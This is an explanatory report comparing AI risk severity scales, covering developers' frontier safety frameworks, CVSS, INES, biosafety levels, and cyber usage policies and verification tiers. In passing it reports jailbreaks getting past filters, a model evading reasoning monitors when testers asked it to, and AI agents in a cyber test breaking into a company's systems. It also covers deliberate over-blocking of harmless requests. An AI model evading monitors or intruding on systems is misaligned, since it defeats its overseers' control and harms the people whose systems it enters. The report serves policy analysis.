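# Common definitions of AI risk severity: whether developers, cloud providers, researchers and governments can agree on one scale

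## What an AI severity level can measure

An AI severity level is a named or numbered step on a scale that ranks how serious a risk, event or flaw involving an AI system is. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, use such levels to decide when a model needs stronger protection. Legislators, security researchers and the people who keep records of AI accidents have drawn up other scales for their own purposes. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, counted 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. Each company writes its own framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them.

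On paper the scales look alike, a short ladder of words or numbers, but their authors grade five different things. Imagine that an extortion gang uses a model to help it break into a hospital's network. Somebody could then grade:

- What the model can do. A tester checks whether it can find an unknown flaw in hospital software and write code that exploits it. The answer is the same whether or not anybody ever misuses the model.
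- What a user asks of it. How ransomware locks files is a student's question. A request for ransomware fitted to one hospital's systems is something else, and the same model may receive both.
- How much harm results: patients hurt, money lost, days without working records.
- How serious the incident was. This takes in more than harm. If the gang reached the machines that run intensive care and then lost its connection by chance, nobody suffered, yet an investigator could still rank the event high.
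- How serious the flaw in the safeguards is. Safeguards are the measures that stop people from misusing or stealing a model, such as training it to refuse or filtering its answers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past them. A trick that frees one odd answer matters less than one that works for almost any attack request.

A single case can rank high on one of these and low on another. A jailbreak may defeat every filter on a model too weak to help an attacker, and a clumsy, outdated model may be involved in a fatal accident. So when a company rates a model "level 3" and a regulator rates an accident "level 3", they are measuring different things, and the matching numbers don't show whether they agree.

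### Severity, likelihood and risk

Severity is how bad the consequences of an event would be. Likelihood is the probability that the event happens over a stated period or number of uses. Risk combines the two, and safety engineers often express it as the product severity × likelihood (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*).

Suppose two bodies assess the same model. Both think the worst plausible attack with its help would kill 1,000 people, so they give it the same severity level. The first body puts the chance of such an attack at 1 in 10,000 per year, which makes the risk 0.1 expected deaths a year. The second puts it at 1 in 100, which makes the risk 10 expected deaths a year. If both had agreed to accept at most one expected death a year, the first would release the model and the second would hold it back.

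Even if both bodies agreed on the likelihood, they could still disagree on how severe the risk is. Suppose both accept 1 in 100, which gives 10 expected deaths a year, but the second points out that attackers would have had a 0.9 in 100 chance without the model. The model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists, is then only 1 expected death a year. That figure depends on the baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues found that frontier developers choose different ones: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. If the baseline moves with each release, every new model can add little risk to the one before while the total keeps climbing.

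Older industries specify acceptable likelihoods in numbers. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which describe levels of model ability that trigger further testing or stronger safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that a model's ability shows only that a harm is possible, and leaves out factors such as who the attackers are and what else they need.

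Companies have a fair reason to grade a model's abilities instead of its risk. They can test what a model does now, but nobody has the accident records needed to calculate the yearly chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe. A number produced without those records can also mislead readers by hiding how uncertain the estimate is. But ability is different from risk, so readers need to know which one a company has graded.

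### Three scales from other fields

Biosafety levels grade the containment that laboratory work requires. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health maintain the American version in a joint manual that dates from 1984. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* describes the manual in its foreword as advice, not regulation.

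*Biosafety Levels*, a guide from ASPR, part of the US health department, describes four biosafety levels (BSLs). BSL-1 is for agents not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults, and it requires little more than good practice and easily cleaned surfaces. BSL-2 is for moderate-risk agents and adds eyewash stations, doors that close and lock automatically, and equipment to decontaminate waste. BSL-3 is for agents that may pass through the air and kill. Researchers do every experiment inside a cabinet or sealed enclosure, and air flows only inward from the corridor. BSL-4 is for life-threatening agents with no vaccine or treatment. Staff work in an isolated zone, in air-supplied suits or through sealed cabinets. *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), a guide from the biosafety association ABSA International, notes that each level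 includes the requirements of those below it.

Laboratories can handle the same microbe at different biosafety levels, depending on the procedure, the volume and the concentration, according to the trade magazine Lab Manager. Many people assumed that the microbe alone set the level, and the World Health Organization eventually gave up on levels. Its laboratory manual of December 2020 discards both biosafety levels and the older sorting of microbes into risk groups, according to Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *The 4th edition of the WHO Laboratory Biosafety Manual has been published* (2021). ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* lists the replacements, which are "heightened control measures" for BSL-2 and BSL-3 and "maximum containment measures" for BSL-4. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI by judging a model's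 danger from its ability alone. Ability is a little like a microbe's risk group, because the danger of a model in use also depends on who can reach it and what safeguards are in place.

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) grades events that have already happened. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed it in 1990. It has seven levels above zero, each about ten times as severe as the one below, according to the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*. The IAEA brochure *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* places Chernobyl (1986) at level 7 and Three Mile Island (1979) at level 5. On this scale, Chernobyl was therefore roughly a hundred times as severe.

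Raters using the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale judge an event by its effect on people and the environment, the state of the barriers inside the installation, and "defence in depth". This last criterion covers the layers of precaution that should have prevented the event, so raters can include near misses. One death from radiation is enough for level 4. Three Mile Island was rated level 5 because the reactor core was severely damaged. A 1989 fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain, which disabled safety systems, was rated level 3, the highest level possible for failed precautions alone.

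Each country voluntarily rates the events on its own territory. It may issue a provisional rating while the facts are still unclear, then a final one with an explanation of any change. The IAEA excludes military activities and malicious acts from the scale. Excluding malicious acts would be awkward in an AI scale based on this design, since Bengio and colleagues list malicious use as one of three main categories of AI risk, along with malfunctions and systemic effects such as job losses.

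The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) grades flaws in software. Its owner is FIRST, a US non-profit organisation that supports computer security response teams, according to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*. The NVD is the National Vulnerability Database, in which the US government publishes scores for known flaws. Under version 3.1 an analyst answers eight questions:

- from where an attacker can strike
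- how difficult the attack is
- what access rights the attacker needs first
- whether a victim has to do something, such as click a link
- whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component (the metric called Scope)
- how badly the attack hurts the confidentiality, the integrity and the availability of the system, three separate questions

Each answer has a numerical value, and a fixed formula turns the eight values into a base score between 0 and 10. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 to 10 Critical.

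Changing one answer in a CVSS rating can move a flaw to a different severity level. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) gives a sample rating for a flaw that an attacker can exploit over the network, with difficulty, using an ordinary account and some help from the victim. The flaw does serious damage to availability and slight damage to confidentiality and integrity. If the analyst judges that the damage spreads, the score is 7.1, which is High. If the analyst changes only that judgement, the score falls to 5.9, which is Medium. In a preliminary survey, eight of 18 experienced users called this metric, Scope, difficult to evaluate.

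CVSS base scores deliberately leave out likelihood. "CVSS is not a measure of risk," the NVD warns. FIRST added a similar caution to version 3.1 in 2019, according to The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023). The current version, 4.0, has separate metric groups for the present threat and the user's own environment, but the NVD fills in only the base metrics.

### When a scale counts as common

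Two organisations have a common scale when one can act on the other's rating without asking what it means. They need to use the same terms and the same cut-offs between levels, reach the same rating when different people grade the same facts, and agree on a response at each level.

A committee can set terms and cut-offs in a document, but they still change over time. A CVSS score of 9.5 was rated High under version 2, which had no Critical band, and has been rated Critical since version 3. American laboratories still use the term BSL-3, which the World Health Organization's manual has dropped.

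Getting different raters to agree is much harder, and CVSS offers the best evidence because so many people use it to rate the same flaws. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compares the NVD's ratings with those of the companies and other bodies allowed to publish their own. Of the 43,997 flaws rated by both, 26,931 (61%) had conflicting scores. On a typical flaw, 73% of the scoring bodies differed from the NVD on at least one of the eight metrics. When software vendors disagreed with the NVD, they tended to score higher, by about 1.2 points, while research organisations tended to score lower. Agreement has improved since 2025.

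Some of that divergence is legitimate. A Linux distributor that switches on a protective feature by default can rightly rate a flaw as less severe than the NVD does. The NVD assumes the worst where details are missing, so it gives a 10.0 to a flaw published with no details. Two raters may therefore follow their own rules correctly and still give scores at opposite ends of the scale.

Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and asked 59 of them to rate the same flaws again nine months later. Of those 59, 68% changed a severity rating. Wunder and colleagues attributed the inconsistency more to ambiguous metrics than to inexperienced raters, which suggests that better wording would help more than better training, although 30% of the users had never read the documentation. FIRST supplies a specification, a user guide and 29 worked examples for CVSS version 3.1, so an AI scale that defines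 each level in a sentence or two is unlikely to be more consistent. Still, 80% of the users found CVSS useful even though 85% called it inconsistent, so a scale can evidently be useful without full agreement.

Biosafety levels specify the response, so a lab assigned BSL-3 must have the required cabinets and airflow. By contrast, the IAEA tells countries not to use INES ratings to trigger emergency action or to compare one country's safety record with another's. CVSS falls between the two. Government mandates and the payment card industry's security rules rely on the NVD's data, as Zhang and colleagues note, but a CVSS score alone does not set a deadline for repairing a flaw. Ziosi and colleagues found that some frontier developers treat reaching a capability threshold as a reason to halt a release, while others treat it as a reason to require particular safeguards.

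An agreed response is especially difficult in AI because the likely users of a common scale have different decisions to make. A developer has to decide whether a model is fit to release and how heavily to guard it, so it cares first about the model's abilities. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power and often host models that other companies built, have to decide whom to serve, which requests to refuse and when to suspend an account. Researchers who look for jailbreaks want to know how urgently to report one and whether it is worse than earlier ones. Governments need a threshold at which legal duties begin, which some statutes set in deaths or dollars, and a way to identify the accidents that warrant investigation. They may also have to decide how much risk is tolerable. In US aviation, the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, sets a figure for tolerable risk, and individual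 companies have to meet it.

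## Risk tiers in companies' own safety frameworks

Frontier AI developers have no such figure to meet. Each company sets the boundaries between its own risk tiers and usually does the rating too. Most of these frameworks began as voluntary policies, although some laws now require developers to publish one.

### What each tier requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two tiers, High and Critical, and applies them in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A High ability significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical ability creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. Both tiers concern events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model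 also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, each of which describes the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm without added protections. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company runs early-warning tests and analyzes a model further if it comes close to a level. Once a model reaches a level, Google DeepMind has to write a safety case, an argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body has to accept it before outside release. In April 2026 the company added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but less than severe harm. This tier has one level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons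 and one for models that might evade human oversight, but none for cyberattacks.

Anthropic has moved away from tiers. Its first policy, in September 2023, sorted both models and protections into AI Safety Levels, a name borrowed from biosafety levels. From October 2024 the term covered only the protections. In February 2026 the company stopped defining future levels because it had found fixed lists of controls too rigid. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. Three concern weapons and automated research. The fourth covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily, and give so much access, that the systems could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe.

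For each threshold, Anthropic gives its own plan and a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry, and the two can differ widely. For a model that could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon, it recommends protections that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to defeat. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use. Anthropic says it cannot follow the industry recommendations alone, because if one developer paused, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

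The table compares the three companies' main thresholds. "Uplift" is how much a model helps someone do harm beyond the tools they already have.

| Area | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | High: meaningful help to a novice, compared with the tools of 2021 | CBRN uplift level 1: enough help to actors with low to medium resources to add expected harm at severe scale | Significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree |
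| New biological or chemical weapons | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people | No separate level | Can stand in for the few world-leading specialists a team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Cyberattacks | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: does this for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and runs new kinds of attack alone | Cyber uplift level 1: enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | No threshold in this policy |
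| AI research | High: equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Acceleration level 1: AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Automation level 1: can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Can replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |

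### One model in several frameworks

Suppose a company trains a model that can, without human guidance, find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and write working attacks on them. Security researchers call such flaws zero-days because the software's maker has had no days to fix them.

OpenAI classifies this model as Critical if it succeeds against many critical systems. OpenAI must then protect the model during development, and halt development if it hasn't yet specified adequate safeguards. If the model needs a person's help or succeeds only against less well-defended targets, OpenAI classifies it as High. OpenAI can then continue building it under the usual security for High models and add the misuse safeguards before release.

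At Google DeepMind the model would probably reach cyber uplift level 1, the only cyber level. This is uncertain because the company grades cyber risk by its consequences, so a tester who has watched the model break into hardened systems must still estimate who would use it and how much damage they would add. The duties are also lighter than OpenAI's. Google DeepMind must write a safety case before it releases the model to outsiders, but it can keep developing the model and using it internally without one. For the model's weights, the files a thief would need to copy it, the company recommends "Security Level 2+", the second level on a scale from the research institute RAND, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It considered and rejected higher security, arguing that automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage from a theft and that tighter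 controls would slow innovation.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold for the same model to cross, but the model could still cross the policy's sabotage threshold if Anthropic's staff relied on it heavily enough. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) announced a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, with its own tiers for cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control. Anyone who read only the better-known policy would wrongly conclude that the company has no cyber tiers.

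OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, defines cyber offence as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by significantly lowering the barriers to entry for attackers. This is looser than either of the company's two cyber thresholds. When OpenAI (2026) published the document in May, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and that the new document showed how its practices fit emerging law.

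Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI also published frameworks in 2025, and each graded something slightly different. Meta started from catastrophic scenarios, one of which was the automated discovery and exploitation of serious zero-days in popular, well-secured software. It rated a model Critical, and would stop developing it, if the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk. It rated a model High, and would not release it, if the model gave significant help but did not make the scenario possible. The example could therefore be High or Critical at Meta, depending partly on what other tools attackers had. Microsoft rated each dangerous ability low, medium, high or critical, and the example would belong near the top. Amazon set a single cyber threshold, which the example would cross, so Amazon would need adequate safeguards before releasing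 the model. xAI set a numerical limit on behaviour, under which its deployed system should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. This limit measures safeguards, so even a model with very strong hacking abilities would pass if it refused nearly every restricted request.

### How OpenAI rated Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) gives the final rating as Critical.

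The evidence came from benchmarks and expert-led tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Since those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs scripts in the Chrome browser. Astra got its own code to run far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it found and used two zero-days in the process. In the expert-led tests, it also built an attack that ran commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file. Another attack gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

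These results are striking, but OpenAI still had to judge whether they met its threshold, which requires exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". The examples it published come from browser software and an operating system. A stricter rater could have called that High and waited for successes against, say, power-grid controllers. On August 7, when OpenAI used the phrase "cannot rule out", a more cautious rater could already have called it Critical.

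OpenAI's next steps are harder to reconcile with the framework as written. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical abilities. OpenAI worked out that response when it already had the model. The safeguards had to stop attackers from using Astra to break into hardened systems, and they had to catch Astra itself if it took harmful actions that nobody had authorised. OpenAI paused the work that did not meet its new security controls and continued some training on a smaller scale. It formally declared the model Critical and the safeguards sufficient for release on the same day, so the rule to halt development never fully applied.

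The tier affected how OpenAI developed and released Astra. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development, limited its most advanced cyber functions at first to a small group of testers, and trained it to refuse more jailbreak requests. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. These changes can't all be credited to the rating, because a two-week pause in training followed a separate incident in which AI agents in a cyber test broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face.

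OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade one of its safeguards, monitors that read the model's written reasoning, when testers told it to try. OpenAI relies partly on these monitors. It had seen no sign that the model was more inclined to break rules in ordinary use, and in most tests Astra behaved better than its predecessor. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that leaves the risk "sufficiently minimized". Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership decides, with oversight from a committee of the company's board.

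OpenAI has since promised to revise the framework. In November it published safeguards for three stages of a model's life: research, internal use and external use. During training, models have no internet connection, and staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Such precautions depend on a model's stage as well as its risk tier.

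### Whether the tiers already form a common scale

These differences are arguably mostly in vocabulary. The companies borrow from one another. OpenAI says that Meta's framework informed its criteria for choosing risk areas, and that its own reports on abilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which several developers share safety practices, notes that every member's framework identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that all twelve covered accountability and how the policy would be updated, and that most also described capability thresholds.

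The argument is strongest for known biological weapons. OpenAI's novice, Anthropic's science graduate and Google DeepMind's actor with low to medium resources are nearly the same kind of person. The baselines are also close, since OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021 and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. If a careful trial showed that a model let biology students make a known pathogen, all three companies would very likely say the model had crossed their threshold.

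Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set different thresholds for how much a model speeds up AI progress. Suppose a model automated enough research to make AI progress three times as fast as in 2024 for half a year. It would cross Anthropic's threshold, which is a doubling, but on this measure it would fall short of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which is a fivefold speed-up. Google DeepMind's threshold is "substantially accelerating", which presumably includes a tripling, but nobody outside the company can be sure. The thresholds also refer to each company's own staff, so even if all three used identical wording, a model that could replace one company's researchers might fail to replace another's.

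The companies also cover different areas of risk. Google DeepMind's weapons level includes nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI tracks those threats as a research topic but sets no tiers for them, and Anthropic's policy has no threshold for them. Of the three, only Google DeepMind has a level for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory. That level covers models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour when the stakes are high.

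The companies also differ on how large a harm must be. OpenAI counts thousands of deaths or grave injuries as severe. Anthropic generally reserves "catastrophic" for threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and for new biological weapons it has in mind harm at least as bad as COVID-19. An attack that killed 5,000 people would be severe by OpenAI's definition but could fall well short of Anthropic's definition of catastrophic.

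The frameworks differ most in their responses. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies, including those of Meta and Microsoft but not those of Amazon or xAI. Several companies have since replaced the texts METR used, so the count describes 2025 better than today. Still, it is consistent with the cyber example, in which the same ability could stop development at one company but not at another.

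Raters also probably would not agree even if they shared a text. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automated AI research. It added that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic was applying its own definition to its own model, and two companies with different definitions and tests would have more room to disagree.

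If companies kept their own terms, a common scale would need a table translating between their risk tiers. Such a table could be written for known biological weapons, but for cyberattacks and AI research, most of the equivalences would depend on the case.

### What an outside score can tell

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the twelve frameworks published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Its 65 weighted criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and reduces risks, and who is responsible. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

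The study also includes a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best practice from the twelve frameworks on every criterion. This is about half of the available marks, so the companies could improve a good deal by learning from one another but would still fall far short of the standard the researchers took from older industries.

The researchers graded companies' written policies, so an 18% score doesn't measure how safe a company is. A developer that ignored a good policy would still score well, and good habits wouldn't make up for a vague policy. The weights are a matter of judgement. Aviation standards may also be unfair to a field that lacks aviation's accident records, although some aviation practices, such as naming who can stop a project, need no statistics. The scores have become dated, since Anthropic rewrote its policy two months after the study appeared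 and dropped its specific lists of future controls.

One company's framework scores four times as high as another's on the same criteria, which would be odd if the frameworks were one scale in different words. Some of that gap must come from governance and testing rather than the tiers themselves, but it is hard to explain by differences in wording.

### Why companies keep their own thresholds

The companies mainly argue that the science is too young. Anthropic says it cannot specify in great detail in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will then be needed. It had earlier found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance, and that dangerous abilities did not fall naturally into numbered levels. Google DeepMind likewise describes its framework as based on early research and expects it to change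 substantially. A common standard written in 2023 would have locked in ideas that the companies themselves have since abandoned.

This is a good reason to be flexible about tests and controls, but a weaker reason to have different definitions. OpenAI's description of Critical cyber ability, for instance, would make sense at any company, and each could choose its own tests and protections. Software security already works roughly this way. Companies that score flaws on a shared scale fix them by different means.

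Companies also have different information. OpenAI bases its thresholds on threat models that draw on its own teams and outside experts, and some of what a company learns about attackers would be risky to publish. Products differ too, and a model that only a few vetted customers use is less dangerous than the same model open to everyone. But a company could record that difference in risk separately from the model's ability.

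Companies also benefit from controlling their own thresholds, though they mention this advantage less. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its AI research threshold so that it would not count as crossed if automation only offset a slowdown from other causes and left overall progress steady. Anthropic explained publicly that it wants to detect runaway self-improvement and that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". This reasoning is plausible, but the change also makes the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic is the company it is supposed to restrain. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes Google DeepMind's new lower tier and stricter security level but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little external accountability.

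Anthropic warns that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment, and it thinks third parties should ultimately decide whose safety arguments are adequate. Google DeepMind says its recommended security levels will be effective only if the entire field applies them.

Some of the companies' rules already depend on their ratings being comparable. When Google DeepMind judges whether a release would add much risk, it may consider whether a rival's public model has reached the same level with weaker protections. Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models in some circumstances if competitors have stronger safety measures than it does. To apply either rule, a company has to rate a competitor's model on its own scale, using whatever the competitor has published under a different scale.

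## How developers and cloud providers define misuse

A risk tier describes what a model can do. To decide whether the model should answer a particular request, a developer also needs a definition of misuse, which it usually sets down in a usage policy and in filters. The usage policy is a contract that lists what customers may not do. The filters are software, often classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. The policy can forbid hacking without permission, but a classifier may be unable to tell who has permission, because it works mainly from text and an extortion gang and a hospital's own security team may type the same words. Testers who compare models use a hazard list, which names the kinds of answer that count as harmful.

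### Anthropic's four categories of cyber use

In July 2026 Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which is available to the public. A less restricted version of the same model, Mythos 5, is available only to vetted users. The classifiers sort requests into four categories. In the table, penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

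| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging power or water systems through their computers | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
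| Benign use | Fixing known flaws; taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic puts an activity in the prohibited category when it helps attackers far more than defenders. It concedes that defenders regularly use some techniques in this category, such as evading antivirus software, but blocks them anyway because they do so much harm in real attacks. High-risk dual use is harder to judge because a penetration tester follows the same steps as a criminal. The distinction depends on who does the work and with whose permission.

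Anthropic treats a search for software flaws as low-risk if other widely available models can find the flaw, and as high-risk if they can't. This test measures marginal risk, so a competitor's new release can move a request from high-risk to low-risk. The test is also difficult for a classifier to apply, because it often has to classify the request before anybody knows what flaw the model will find.

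### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this "safety margin", under which a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 security requests, of which 20 are harmful. At one setting, it stops 16 of the 20 and blocks 100 harmless requests. At a stricter setting, it stops 19 but blocks 1,000 harmless requests, so stopping three more harmful requests means blocking 900 more harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic faced a similar trade-off with Fable 5 and chose a much wider safety margin than for any earlier model. When the filter blocked a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

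The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, and with a wide margin that may be a harmless one that the filter blocked as a precaution. Anthropic classed the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension in June 2026 as one of these. Outsiders who see a normally blocked request get through therefore can't tell from that alone whether the model has done anything dangerous.

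Some work that Anthropic had classed as high-risk in July was open to the public later the same year. The company's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the next version could search for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Partly as a result, users of its programming tool, Claude Code, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Penetration testing still goes to the Opus models.

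### Vetting the user

OpenAI defines cyber abuse more by whether the user has permission than by the technique used. Its policy forbids customers from compromising the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information system. Dual-use work counts as abuse if the user has malicious intent, lacks proper authorisation or goes beyond what was authorised.

A model can't confirm from a prompt that a user has authorisation, so OpenAI vets its users. Everyone starts with standard safeguards, which OpenAI considers suitable for reviewing and patching code. The Daybreak Blue tier is for work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red, which is open to organisations but generally not to individuals, is for advanced security tests that the system's owner has authorised. Both tiers reduce refusals without removing every safeguard. Blue is enough to reduce refusals from GPT-6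 Sol, but users need Red for the same effect with the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. This fits the principle in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) that vetting should become stricter as a model becomes more powerful or permissive.

In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's. OpenAI, it reported, was putting less weight on restricting what models can do and more on verifying who uses them. That contrast has narrowed. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had a single level of access until October 2026 and now has three:

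- Defense Access is for security teams and individual researchers.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks. It covers up to 75 users, and applicants must show evidence such as testing accreditation or professional certificates.
- Specialized Access is for authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It covers up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

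Anthropic bans some acts in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Its July list of prohibited uses was longer and included all malware development, but Red Team Access now covers the development of offensive tools. At least some "prohibited" uses therefore seem to be prohibited only to the general public.

A user's category can also change even if their work doesn't. Helton describes in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* how Anthropic's filter blocked a request in Claude Code. A few days after Helton registered for the verification programme, Anthropic approved the account for dual-use security work.

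### The cloud providers' own rules

Cloud providers' rules are broader but less detailed on cyberattacks. The Responsible AI Policy of Amazon Web Services (AWS), dated January 2025, covers other companies' models as well as Amazon's. It bans deception, violations of privacy, harm to minors, attempts to get round safety filters, and weapons that kill without human authorisation or control. It has no category for cyberattacks, which fall under AWS's general Acceptable Use Policy of 2021. That policy forbids customers to violate the "security, integrity, or availability" of any network, computer or device.

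The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services prohibits content that supports "unlawful active attacks or malware campaigns that cause technical harms". But the standard content filters on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, sort harmful content into hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grade each as safe, low, medium or high. A working exploit could be rated "safe" in all four categories, since it need not contain hateful or violent language.

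According to Anthropic's programme rules, Google Cloud customers who want Anthropic's vetted access must accept Google Cloud's separate Advanced AI Safety Addendum for the Claude model they use.

### One authorised security test

Suppose a hospital hires a small firm to break into its records network and gives written permission. One of the firm's testers asks a model to write an exploit for a flaw in the login page.

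If the firm has no special access, Fable 5.1 passes the request to an Opus model. That may not help, because Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes filters on those models too. Red Team Access allows the technique, but the firm needs a second approval because it is working for a client. Anthropic would treat the job as a managed service, in which the firm's staff operate the model and give the hospital only finished results that they have checked. The hospital's own red team would not need the second approval to run the same test.

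OpenAI's policy allows the test once the hospital has explicitly authorised it, but GPT-6.2 Astra will keep its standard safeguards until the firm has Daybreak Red and switches it on. A freelance tester would have trouble at both companies, since individuals can't apply for either company's red-team tier.

The AWS rules probably allow the test because the hospital consented to it, and a test that the owner ordered hardly violates the owner's security. Microsoft's use of the word "unlawful" also suggests that consent is enough, but its code separately bars any use that can inflict harm on organisations. The code's exception for testing covers Microsoft's own generative AI services and does not mention a client's network. A cautious lawyer could reasonably ask Microsoft for confirmation before the test began.

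If the client were a power-grid operator, Anthropic would require Specialized Access, with the US government involved in the review. OpenAI's published tiers don't separate the two clients in this way.

### When the cloud provider hosts another company's model

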